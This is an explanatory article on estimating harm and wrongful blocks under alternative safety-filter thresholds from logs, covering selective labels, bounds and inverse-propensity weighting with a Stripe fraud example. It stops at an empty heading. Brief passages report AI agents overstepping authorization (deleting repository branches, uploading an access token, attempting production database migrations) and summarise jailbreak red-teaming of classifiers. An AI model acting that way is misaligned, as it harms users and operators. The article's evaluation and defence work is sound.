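# Evaluating alternative safety-filter thresholds from production logs: inverse-propensity and kernel estimators when harmful cases are rarely logged

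## Safety filters, their logs and the question about another threshold

A safety filter uses a classifier to score how dangerous a request, a response or an action by an AI agent (a model that runs commands and uses tools on someone's behalf) is, and blocks every case that scores at or above an adjustable threshold. Companies that offer language models use such filters to stop the models from, for example, helping with a weapon or deleting a customer's files. Lowering the threshold tightens the filter, and raising it loosens the filter. Before changing the threshold, an operator would want to know how much more harm would get through or how many more harmless users would be blocked, and the easiest place to look is the log of the filter's past decisions. Statistical methods for such questions are known as off-policy evaluation. Much of the applied work comes from advertising and content recommendation,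 where the logs are rather different.

### From score to decision

*Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service, describes how the service scores a text or an image from 0 to 1 in each of thirteen categories, such as violence or instructions for illicit acts. For example, a single frame from a war film gets 0.86 for violence. Customers decide what to do with the scores. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that those policies may need recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model. A threshold of 0.80 is therefore meaningful only for a specific version of a specific classifier.

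The simplest block is a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a softer one, the fallback, in which a less capable model answers when a classifier fires on a biology request to the company's model Claude Fable 5. In the programming agent Claude Code, the filter checks risky actions before they run, and a denial goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, three denials in a row or twenty in total stop the agent and bring in a human. All of these count as blocks, but the harm from a mistaken one varies. A wrongful refusal withholds the whole answer, while a wrongful denial usually means the agent has to make one more attempt.

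An operator can choose a threshold by deciding how much blocking is tolerable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set several of their thresholds so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models. This fixes the refusal rate but doesn't show how much harmful content gets through. Test sets of harmful prompts can help estimate that, but the results depend on which set is used. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter called Jev gave the prompts in the AdvBench test set much higher scores on average than the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so a threshold that looks highly effective on AdvBench alone may protect less well against other harmful requests. The operator's own traffic will differ from both sets, which is the reason to use the production log.

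### What one row of the log holds

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a general system for learning from logged decisions, which they deployed mainly for content recommendation. It records four things about each interaction: the context, the action, the reward that followed, and the probability with which the system chose that action. For a safety filter, the row holds the case (the request, the response if one exists, perhaps the account's history), its score, the decision, the probability of that decision, and the outcome if anybody saw one. Four invented rows from a filter that always blocks at 0.80 might look like this:

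| Case | Score | Decision | Probability of that decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a tax form | 0.02 | release | 1 | no harm reported |
| Agent edits a server setting | 0.76 | release | 1 | outage, reported nine days later |
| Question about a toxin | 0.85 | block | 1 | unknown |
| Request for malware | 0.97 | block | 1 | unknown |

Reports of harm, which fill the last column, arrive late and through another system, so someone has to join each complaint or outage to the right row. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a design in which the server gives each decision an identifier for that purpose. An operator who reads the log too early will count harms that haven't been reported yet as no harm. Agarwal and colleagues made their system wait equally long on every row before using it, because feedback arrives faster for some actions than for others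 and the difference biases the data. They also warn against logging only the pipeline's final output. On the news site MSN, editors sometimes overrode the system's choice by locking a story in place, and typical systems record only the override. The same error can occur in a safety filter's log wherever an allowlist or a human reviewer can overrule the filter.

The probability column is easy to leave out because day-to-day operation does not need it. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* lists missing probabilities among the common difficulties with real logs, even where the system did randomize. Companies that build products on another provider's filtered service see even less. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes a format in which a blocked request returns a refusal flag, usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio",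 and, after a fallback, the name of the model that answered. The response includes no score or probability. The provider may keep both, but these companies cannot run the calculations from their own records.

### The filter as a contextual bandit

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where a gambler learns what an arm pays only by pulling it. A context $x$ arrives, a policy picks an action $a$, and an outcome $y$ follows. The log records that outcome only for the chosen action. For a filter, $x$ is the case, $a$ is release or block, and $y$ is 1 if harm follows and 0 if it does not.

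The filter is a lopsided bandit, because only one of its two actions teaches the operator anything about harm. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the same structure in lending and in bail decisions, where a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends only after releasing that defendant before trial. There too a score and a threshold can settle who gets accepted, and the outcome stays hidden for everyone else. (The direction is reversed: a lender accepts high scores, a safety filter releases low ones.)

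The logging policy, $\pi_0$, is the rule the filter followed when the log was recorded, such as "block at 0.80 or above". The target policy, $\pi$, is the rule the operator wants to evaluate, such as "block at 0.90 or above". Either rule may be randomized.

The propensity, $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, is the probability that the logging policy takes the logged decision $a$ given the case $x$. Suppose a filter randomly releases one in 100 of the cases it would normally block, including those with a score of 0.85. A released case with that score then has a propensity of 0.01, and a blocked case with the same score has a propensity of 0.99. The propensity of releasing a case that the filter would normally block, here 0.01, is also called the release probability.

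The importance weight is the target policy's probability of the logged decision divided by its propensity:

$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

A target policy that blocks only at scores of 0.90 or higher would certainly release a case scored 0.85. A logged case with that score therefore gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 if it was released and 0/0.99 = 0 if it was blocked.

Overlap means that every decision the target policy could take had a positive probability under the logging policy: wherever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$, also $\pi_0(a \mid x) > 0$. If a filter always blocked at a threshold of 0.80, its log lacks overlap for a target threshold of 0.90, because a case scored 0.85 had no chance of release. *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025) calls this condition common support. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on advertising for the Bing search engine, conclude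 in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that someone has to actively randomize decisions while the data are being collected.

### Harm let through and harmless cases blocked

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, define the value of a policy as the average reward it earns over the contexts that arrive and the actions it picks. With harm in the place of reward, this becomes

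$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big]$$

where $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance that harm follows when the policy takes action $a$ in case $x$. Suppose that a block does no harm of this kind. (For a fallback that is an approximation, since the weaker model may still help a little.) Only the release term is then left, and a filter with threshold $t$ releases exactly the cases that score below $t$.

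Cases with the same score get the same treatment, so it is enough to know how many there are and how many of them are harmful. Let $f(s)$ be the density of scores in the traffic, and let $r(s)$ be the share of cases at score $s$ that would do harm if the filter released them. The harm let through at threshold $t$ is

$$H(t) = \int_0^t r(s)\,f(s)\,ds$$

and the matching expression for benign cases wrongly blocked is

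$$B(t) = \int_t^1 \big(1 - r(s)\big)\,f(s)\,ds$$

Both are shares of all traffic, so multiplying them by the number of exchanges gives counts. An operator who cares about severity can define $r(s)$ as the average damage at score $s$ instead of the share of harmful cases, and the formula for $H$ stays the same.

Now compare a current threshold $t_0$ with a looser one, $t_1$. Everything below $t_0$ passes under both and everything from $t_1$ upwards stops under both, so the comparison comes down to the band, the cases whose scores lie between the two thresholds:

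$$H(t_1) - H(t_0) = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} r(s)\,f(s)\,ds$$

$$B(t_0) - B(t_1) = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big(1 - r(s)\big)\,f(s)\,ds$$

The first line is the additional harm under the looser threshold, and the second is the wrongful blocks it would avoid. Together they make up the share of traffic in the band, which the operator can count because the filter scores every case, blocked or not. The operator therefore knows the density $f$ but not $r$ inside the band.

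$r$ usually can't be read directly off the score. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that a text or image belongs in a category, and a confidence of 0.85 does not mean that 85 in 100 such cases would do harm. Where harmful requests are very rare, most of the people whose requests score high may be harmless.

$H(t)$ also describes only the period of the log. Bottou and colleagues ask how the system would have performed if another model had been in place when the data came in and users had not reacted to the change. The bandit model makes the same simplification when it treats each case as separate from the next. This assumption fits some filters poorly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, for example, describes safeguards that can temporarily cut off a user or a whole organization once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, so one decision can remove many later cases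 from the log.

### Harm in the text and harm after release

How much of $r$ anyone can find out depends on what counts as harm. Some harm can be judged from the text alone. For example, a grader can tell that working instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous without waiting for anything to happen. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, language models write a list of criteria for each dangerous question and then check how many of them a response satisfies. A response counts as harmful if it scores at least half as high as the response from a model without safeguards.

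For harm of this sort, a blocked case can still be graded if the text exists. A filter on responses leaves at least the text generated before the cutoff, but a filter on requests stops the exchange before the model writes anything, so the grader has only the request. Where reliable labels are available for both blocked and released cases, the operator can do what Bottou and colleagues call replaying the data. In their example, the true label of each picture is on file whatever an image classifier answers, so a researcher can run any alternative classifier over the same pictures and count its mistakes. The operator could test another threshold just as easily.

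Other outcomes appear only after release. A reviewer cannot tell from the text of a chemistry explanation whether the reader used it to study for an exam or to poison someone. Agents' actions are even harder to judge this way, because their outcomes are changes in systems outside the conversation. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that attempted migrations on a production database. The damage from deleting a branch depends on whether anyone needed it, which a reviewer cannot tell from the command alone. Benefits are no easier to predict, since a command that would end an outage can look as risky as one that would cause it. If the filter blocks the action, neither the harm nor the benefit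 occurs, so the operator has no outcome to label and faces a bandit problem.

Good examples of this second kind are hard to come by. To test its filter for agents, Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its staff but only 52 real actions that overstepped what the user had authorized, because each of those required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. (The two numbers come from separate collections, so their ratio is not a rate of misbehaviour.)

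Delivery, meaning whether a response reached the user, is another separate measurement. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* uses delivery as its main outcome and acknowledges that it is not the same as harmful assistance. A dangerous-sounding request can get a useless answer, and counting that delivery as harmful would overstate the harm.

### A running example

As an invented example, suppose an operator has a log of 10 million exchanges from a filter with a threshold of 0.80 and is considering a looser threshold of 0.90. In the log, 10,000 exchanges have scores between the two thresholds. Of these, 100 are harmful, meaning they would do harm if the filter released them, and the other 9,900 are benign.

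In the notation above, the band is 0.1% of the traffic and $r$ averages 0.01 across it. Moving the threshold would add 100 harmful releases and avoid blocking 9,900 benign users. The operator can count the total traffic of 10 million and the 10,000 in the band, but doesn't know how many of those 10,000 are harmful. A useful estimator has to come close to the true figure of 100 using the rows in the log.

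Harmful cases are rare, and those in the band make up one exchange in 100,000. The filter is also designed to block these cases, so few of them appear in the log as released. A recommender system, by contrast, mostly shows people what it predicts they will like.

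## What a log from a fixed threshold shows

A filter usually applies its threshold without randomness. If the threshold is 0.80, a score of 0.79 always passes and a score of 0.80 never does. A log from such a filter is good evidence about a tighter threshold, but it contains almost no information about the harm under a looser one, even if the log is longer.

### Replaying a tighter threshold

Suppose the operator in the running example considers tightening the filter from 0.80 to 0.70. Only the cases that scored between those two values would get different treatment, and the filter released every one of them. The operator can pick out their rows and add up the harm:

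$$\widehat{H}(0.80)-\widehat{H}(0.70)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{0.70\le s_i<0.80\}\,y_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows, $s_i$ is the score of case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it did not. For example, if 40,000 exchanges scored in that range and 80 of them led to harm, we can tell by counting that the tighter threshold would have prevented 80 harms and blocked 39,920 harmless exchanges.

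The filter never blocked any of these cases and the target policy would block them all, so strictly speaking overlap fails. Replay still works because the operator has specified in advance, rather than learned from the log, that a block does no harm of this kind. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) treats lending the same way, giving a denied loan a known, fixed outcome. The operator has specified only the harm, and the log doesn't show how much a wrongly blocked user loses or what an agent does when it retries after a block.

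Harms not yet reported make tightening the threshold look less useful than it is. The operator must also be able to work out what the other rule would have decided. D'Amour calls this backtesting and points out that it works for software but not for people, since nobody can find out afterwards how a loan officer who saw an AI system's advice would have decided without it. If human reviewers can overrule a filter, the operator can replay the filter's decisions but not the reviewers'.

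### Loosening and the missing outcomes

Overlap also fails for the looser threshold of 0.90, and here no declared value replaces the missing outcomes. Release had a propensity of zero throughout the band, so a released case would have an importance weight of 1/0.

A computer program would never perform that division, because the log has no released case in the band to weight. Every row there records a block, which the looser threshold would never make, so every row gets a weight of 0/1 = 0. An inverse-propensity estimator, which averages the outcomes multiplied by their weights, then returns the same harm for 0.90 as for 0.80. It estimates the additional harm as exactly zero when the truth is 100, and it gives no error message, so the analyst has to check overlap separately. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a study of how AI agents choose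 among tools, includes such a check. It reports the affected value as "not identified" instead of dropping the affected cases or filling the gap with a model's prediction.

D'Amour ran into the same asymmetry as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records could be used to check the AI system's judgment when it would have refused loans that the loan officers approved. There were no such records when the system would have approved loans that the officers refused, because those loans were never made.

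Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), whose main example is bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They could easily calculate the effect of jailing more people because the outcomes of released defendants were on file. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom judges had jailed, they had to use the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. This assumes that judges didn't act on relevant information missing from the records, an assumption the researchers checked in several ways.

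This borrowing is possible because judges disagree with one another and with the algorithm. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, so the researchers could observe outcomes even in that group. Cases were also assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could see what happened when lenient judges released the sort of defendant that strict judges jailed. A fixed threshold produces no such variation. It blocked every exchange that scored 0.85, no matter how similar the exchange was to ones it let through.

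Lenders have faced this problem for longer, and they call the attempt to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid "reject inference". *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) reviews three approaches: extending a model of the accepted applicants to the rejected ones, using the distribution of the rejected applicants' characteristics, and bringing in supplementary information. It concludes that the distribution doesn't help without additional assumptions. Likewise, even the full text of every request in the band doesn't show a filter's operator which ones would have done harm.

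The first approach fits a model to the accepted cases, which are numerous, and extends it to scores above the threshold. If harm followed two in 1,000 exchanges just below the threshold, the model might predict three or four in 1,000 just above it. That prediction may be right, but it can't be checked against the log, which has no outcomes for blocked exchanges. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the records omit nothing relevant. Many of these corrections give extra weight to accepted cases that resemble the rejected ones, but a fixed threshold leaves no accepted cases with the rejected scores.

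*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a small example of how wrong a model can be when it is trained only on accepted cases. Every applicant would have a good outcome, but the lender accepts only one type, which makes up a tenth of the population. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes the accepted type look better and the rejected type look worse. Training on all applicants would set this number to zero, its minimum, but training on only the accepted tenth pushes it to its maximum. The model then predicts the highest risk it can for the other nine tenths. A safety filter retrained only on what it released could go wrong in the same way.

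### The band and the worst case

The operator doesn't need the total harm under each threshold, only the difference, and Li proves when a log can supply it. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the policies under comparison, $\pi_0$ the logging policy, and $l$ and $u$ the lowest and highest possible outcomes. Without further assumptions about the missing outcomes, the log fixes the difference at a single value only if $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ agree on every action that $\pi_0$ never took. Otherwise it leaves a range of values, whose width is

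$$W=(u-l)\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\big|\pi_1(a\mid x)-\pi_2(a\mid x)\big|\Big]$$

Take the thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90. Outside the band they make the same decisions, so those cases add nothing to the sum. Inside it, the one action that the logging policy never took is release. One threshold always releases these cases and the other never does, so each case in the band adds 1. Harm is either 0 or 1, which makes $u-l$ equal to 1, and $W$ is simply the band's share of the traffic, 0.001. (For a tighter threshold the action missing from the log is the block. Its outcome can only be the declared value of zero, so the width is zero as well.)

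The cancellation makes it possible to compare some plans whose total harm is unknown. Suppose an operator who has always blocked at 0.80 wants to let verified researchers through up to 0.90. The operator is deciding whether to also tighten the filter to 0.70 for everyone else. The log cannot show the total harm under either plan, because both release researchers' requests that the filter has always blocked. But both plans treat researchers identically, so the unknown harm from those requests cancels out, and replay gives the difference in harm from everyone else's requests.

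Li tested the idea on 1,930 public tasks in which an agent has to pick the right function or none. In five runs on artificial logs, some functions could never be selected. One of the compared policies kept the old choice wherever the log lacked the evidence to compare it with the new one, and this made the difference identifiable in all five runs. This precaution doesn't help an operator who wants to loosen a threshold, because it would keep every case in the band blocked.

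For the running example, the formula gives

$$0\;\le\;H(0.90)-H(0.80)\;\le\;0.001$$

which means between 0 and 10,000 additional harmful releases. At the lower end all the exchanges in the band are harmless, and at the upper end all of them are harmful. Both situations would have produced the same log, row for row, so no analysis of that log can tell them apart. Reporting such a range in place of a single number is called partial identification.

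A log ten times as long would hold 100 million exchanges, with 100,000 in the band. The bounds would run from 0 to 100,000, which is still 0 to 0.1% of traffic. More data improves only the estimate of how many cases fall in the band, and with 10,000 cases that estimate is already accurate to within about 2%. An operator can narrow the bounds by assuming that the rate of harm changes smoothly with the score, but the narrowing then depends on that assumption.

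The benefit has the same bounds. If $h$ of the exchanges in the band are harmful, loosening the threshold avoids $10{,}000-h$ wrongful blocks. If each harmful release counts as a loss of 1 and each wrongful block as a smaller loss $\ell$, the net loss from loosening is $h-\ell(10{,}000-h)$, which can range from $-10{,}000\,\ell$ to $10{,}000$. The width of that range, $(1+\ell)$ times the size of the band, matches the expression D’Amour gives for an AI system that would accept cases the people in charge had denied.

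Suppose the operator considers one harmful release as bad as 1,000 wrongful blocks, so that $\ell=0.001$. Loosening the threshold is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 10 of the 10,000 exchanges are harmful. If one harmful release is as bad as 50 wrongful blocks, the limit is about 196. The true number is 100, so loosening is worthwhile only in the second case. The operator cannot determine this from the log, which is consistent with any number of harmful exchanges from 0 to 10,000.

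Older logs can sometimes shrink the band. If the filter once ran at 0.85 for a month, that month's log has outcomes for scores from 0.80 to 0.85, and only outcomes from 0.85 to 0.90 remain unknown. This works if the classifier was the same version and the traffic was similar. D’Amour describes a related result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which a randomized trial of two live decision systems bounds the performance of a third more tightly than a comparison with either one alone.

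### What shadow deployment adds

Shadow deployment means running a new filter on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. It adds nothing to the log if the new filter only changes the threshold on the same classifier, because the scores are already logged. Counting the rows with scores of 0.90 or above shows how often the looser filter would have flagged something.

Shadow deployment is more useful when the classifier itself is new. The two filters then disagree on scattered cases instead of a single interval of scores, but as with a threshold change, the log records outcomes only for cases the old filter released. Replay therefore works for released cases that the new filter flags, but not for blocked cases that it would pass. If the filters read responses, the old one may also have cut a response off before the new one had enough text to judge.

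Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way. A small probe reads the internal activations of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The system then decides using a weighted combination of the two scores. In a shadow deployment on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with 0.38% for the earlier system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025).

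The improvement is real but probably smaller than the gap between those two numbers. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. That filter covered only chemical weapons, while the newer classifiers also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the last-generation design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Comparing against that figure is fairer and gives a reduction of about a third. Two of their intermediate systems refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

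These figures also show that a threshold calibrated on public chats can produce a different refusal rate in production. The last-generation system and the one that refused 0.038% had the same target refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. On production traffic, both refused less than 0.1%, and one refused about twice as much as the other.

A flag rate includes correct flags as well as mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. The two are close if almost nobody was attempting anything dangerous, which is plausible but can't be established from the flag rate alone. The flag rate also gives no information about the dangerous requests that the system failed to flag.

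### Evidence of harm from outside the log

To measure harm, both teams used attacks created for testing. Sharma and colleagues built a dataset of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They then searched for thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals under set limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals. Cunningham and colleagues used red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found no attack that worked on all eight.

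The last-generation system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average. Finding only one is encouraging, but if the attempts were independent, a count that low would occur by chance about one time in nine even at the old rate. The result also depends on who is attacking. For an intermediate system, the paid red-teamers found no attack that drew answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Above all, the vulnerability rate is measured per deliberate attack. To convert it into harm per million production queries, the operator would need to know how many users attack the system and how skilled they are.

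Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In August, Anthropic reported that an update to the biology filter let more requests through, reducing biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. These two figures can't be combined to show how many more biology questions the model now answers, because the 5% counts sessions and covers the safeguards for every subject.

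Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology content the classifier should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, which is more than a change of threshold. A retrained classifier can score the same request differently, so a fallback counted in the 85% may have disappeared either because the classifier now recognizes an ordinary question about lab results or because it now misses something dangerous.

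Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement doesn't give a miss rate, describe how this was tested, or estimate how many harmful requests the new filter lets through that the old one would have stopped. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep such details from attackers, and it may have better evidence internally. An outsider can tell from the published figures that users will see far fewer fallbacks, but not how the risk changed.

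Anthropic did publish a figure for harm when it tightened the same model's cybersecurity filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the new classifier blocks a specific attack technique, described in an Amazon report, in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The technique was already known, so Anthropic could run it against the new filter and count the blocks. There is no list of the harmful requests that a looser biology filter might let through, so Anthropic can't test for them in the same way.

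## Inverse-propensity estimates from randomly released cases

When harm appears only after release, an operator has to release some cases in the band to learn how much harm it contains. The simplest way is to release a small random share of the cases the filter would normally block. Because the operator sets the probability of release, they know how many similar cases each released case represents.

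Lenders have sometimes gone further and dropped the filter for a sample of applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from the German lender Kreditech, which granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted 1.7 times as often as loans to applicants who had passed the scoring. Kreditech rejected about 31% of the applicants it scored, so if the 1,967 borrowers resembled applicants in general, rejected applicants would have defaulted a little over three times as often as accepted ones.

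A safety filter's operator would probably want a release probability far below 1. Suppose the filter in the running example releases 1% of the exchanges it would normally block. Of the 10,000 exchanges in the band, about 100 get through, and on average one of them is harmful. Each released exchange counts 100 times, so one observed harm gives an estimate of 100, which is the true number. But the filter could also, by chance, release no harmful exchanges or two, and the estimate would then be 0 or 200.

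### The estimator and why it is unbiased

Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the filter releases case $x$. Here it is 1 below the current threshold of 0.80 and 0.01 from there upwards. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the filter released case $i$ and 0 if it blocked it. The inverse-propensity estimator (IPS) of the harm let through at a threshold $t$ is

$$\widehat{H}_{\text{IPS}}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{s_i<t\}\,A_i}{e(x_i)}\,y_i$$

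The fraction is the importance weight of a released case. Blocked cases add nothing to the sum, because either their weight or their harm is zero.

To see that the estimator is right on average, take a single case $x$ with a score below $t$, and let $\mu(x)$ be the chance that harm follows if the filter releases it. The release depends on a random draw that has nothing to do with whether the case is harmful, so

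$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{A\,y}{e(x)}\,\Big|\,x\Big]=\frac{e(x)\,\mu(x)}{e(x)}=\mu(x)$$

Cases that score $t$ or higher contribute zero. Averaging over all traffic then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{H}_{\text{IPS}}(t)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{s<t\}\,\mu(x)\big]=\int_0^t r(s)\,f(s)\,ds=H(t)$$

The two copies of $e(x)$ cancel only if overlap holds and the number in the denominator is the probability the filter really used.

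The proof doesn't assume a model of harm or any particular meaning for the score. A poor classifier lets more harm through, but the operator can still estimate how much. Overlap is needed only below the target threshold, so an operator considering a threshold of 0.90 can always block a malware request scored 0.97 without biasing the estimate.

The weighting comes from survey statistics. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) estimated the total for a population whose members had unequal chances of being sampled. They divided each sampled value by that member's chance of selection and added the results. For example, if a survey visits every large estate but only one small farm in 50, each estate counts once and each sampled farm counts 50 times. In a filter's log, cases below the threshold are like the estates, and cases that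 would normally be blocked are like the farms. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) credit Horvitz and Thompson with the version now used for contextual bandits.

### Stripe's fraud filter

The payments company Stripe used this method for its fraud filter. Michael Manapat, who managed a product group there, explained it in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, and said the idea came from a paper on advertising by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook. Stripe's classifier scores every payment for the risk that the cardholder will later dispute it as fraudulent. In the talk's example, the filter blocks payments that score above 50 out of 100. When a business complains that the filter is turning away good customers, Stripe wants to know what would happen if it raised the threshold to 70. Safety operators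 face the same question with filters that block harmful cases.

Manapat's first design lets through a random 5% of the payments above 50. The talk illustrates it with invented numbers for one million payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Released | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Released and legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Released and fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |

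Precision, the share of payments above the threshold that are fraudulent, is 4,000/5,000, or 0.80. The weights don't affect it because every payment in the calculation has the same weight. They do affect recall, the share of all fraud that scores above the threshold. Each released payment above 50 represents 20 payments, so the 4,000 observed frauds become an estimated 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds below the threshold gives a total of 90,000 and a recall of 80,000/90,000, or 0.89. Omitting the weights would underestimate recall at 4,000/14,000, or 0.29.

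The 0.89 figure describes a filter that always blocks above 50. The filter that collected the data let 4,000 frauds through to measure the rest, so it stopped about 76,000 of the 90,000, or 84%.

Stripe's example is also much easier than our running example of the safety filter. Four in five payments above Stripe's threshold are fraudulent, so releasing 5% of them yields thousands of frauds, while the safety filter's 1% release yields about one harmful exchange.

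### Other thresholds from the same rows

Once the log holds weighted outcomes from above the threshold, the operator can use them to evaluate other thresholds. Manapat shows this with six payments, whose release probabilities vary with the score. The slides for the talk list them all:

| Score | Release probability | Decision | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | release | legitimate | 1 |
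| 45 | 1 | release | fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | block | unknown | none |
| 60 | 0.25 | release | legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.20 | release | fraud | 5 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | block | unknown | none |

For any threshold, the analyst adds up the weights of the released payments above it and calculates how much of that total is fraud. The denominator for recall is the total weight of all observed fraud, which is 6.

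| Threshold | Weight above it | Fraud in that weight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Lowering the threshold to 40 catches one more fraud, the payment scored 45. The filter always released payments with that score, so this is ordinary replay. The estimate for raising the threshold to 62 depends on the random releases. The only released payment between 50 and 62 was legitimate and has a weight of 4, so the estimate is four wrongful blocks avoided and no additional fraud let through.

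That is too little evidence to justify changing a threshold, and Manapat uses the example only to show the arithmetic. The payment scored 55 is in the same band and may have been fraudulent, but it stayed blocked. The weights add up to 11, although there were only six payments. Their sum would average six over many repeats of the random draws, but a single set of draws can give a total far from six.

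With enough rows, the method has a large advantage over an A/B test, which needs a separate share of live traffic for each threshold. An operator can use a single log with random releases to evaluate any number of thresholds, including ones nobody had thought of when the filter was running. Agarwal and colleagues give error bounds for comparing $K$ policies at once. The error grows only with the logarithm of $K$ when all the policies share one log, but it can grow with the square root of $K$ in an A/B test. The bound for the shared log also depends on the smallest propensity, so an operator who cuts the release probability to a tenth of its value needs a log ten times as long to keep the same guarantee.

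### Releasing less at higher scores

Stripe's uniform 5% release probability gives a payment scored 51 the same chance of release as one scored 100. The classifier's prediction is uncertain for the first and nearly certain for the second, so releasing the second costs more and provides less information. Manapat therefore replaced the single probability with a curve that falls as the score rises. The filter releases many payments just above 50, fewer at 60 and 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. Stripe's real curve was much flatter than the one on the slide. Manapat compares this to a monthly budget. If the risk team will accept $10,000 of deliberate fraud, it should spend most of that on payments whose outcome is in doubt.

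The estimator stays unbiased under any such curve, because each row has its own weight and the proof applies to each case separately. But a steep curve produces enormous weights. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a single payment with a weight as high as 10,000 entered or left the window.

Operators of safety filters have a further reason to release few high-scoring cases. Stripe can measure its losses in dollars and set a limit in advance, but an operator may be unable to limit the damage from releasing a request for help with a weapon.

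### The retrained model that did worse

Random releases also provide training data. In Manapat's account, Stripe trains a first model on payments from January to September 2013, validates it on October's, and then uses it to block payments. It leaves out November and December because disputes can take two months to arrive. A year later, Stripe repeats the procedure with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The second model does much worse than the first, both in validation and in production.

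The main reason for the drop is that the first model was already blocking payments while the second model's training data was being collected. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large drop. In the abstract for a talk with the same title, Manapat writes that the new training set contains far less fraud, and that most of what remains is the kind the old model missed. A model trained on this data learns to recognize that kind of fraud. If it then replaces the old model, it hasn't been trained to catch the ordinary fraud that the old model used to block.

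To fix this, Stripe trained and validated on the released payments with the same weights as before, so under the 5% rule each released payment that would have been blocked counts 20 times. The explanation is plausible, but the talk gives no figures for either model. A direct test would be to train two models on the same months of data, one with the weighted releases and one without, and compare their performance.

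### What to log at the moment of decision

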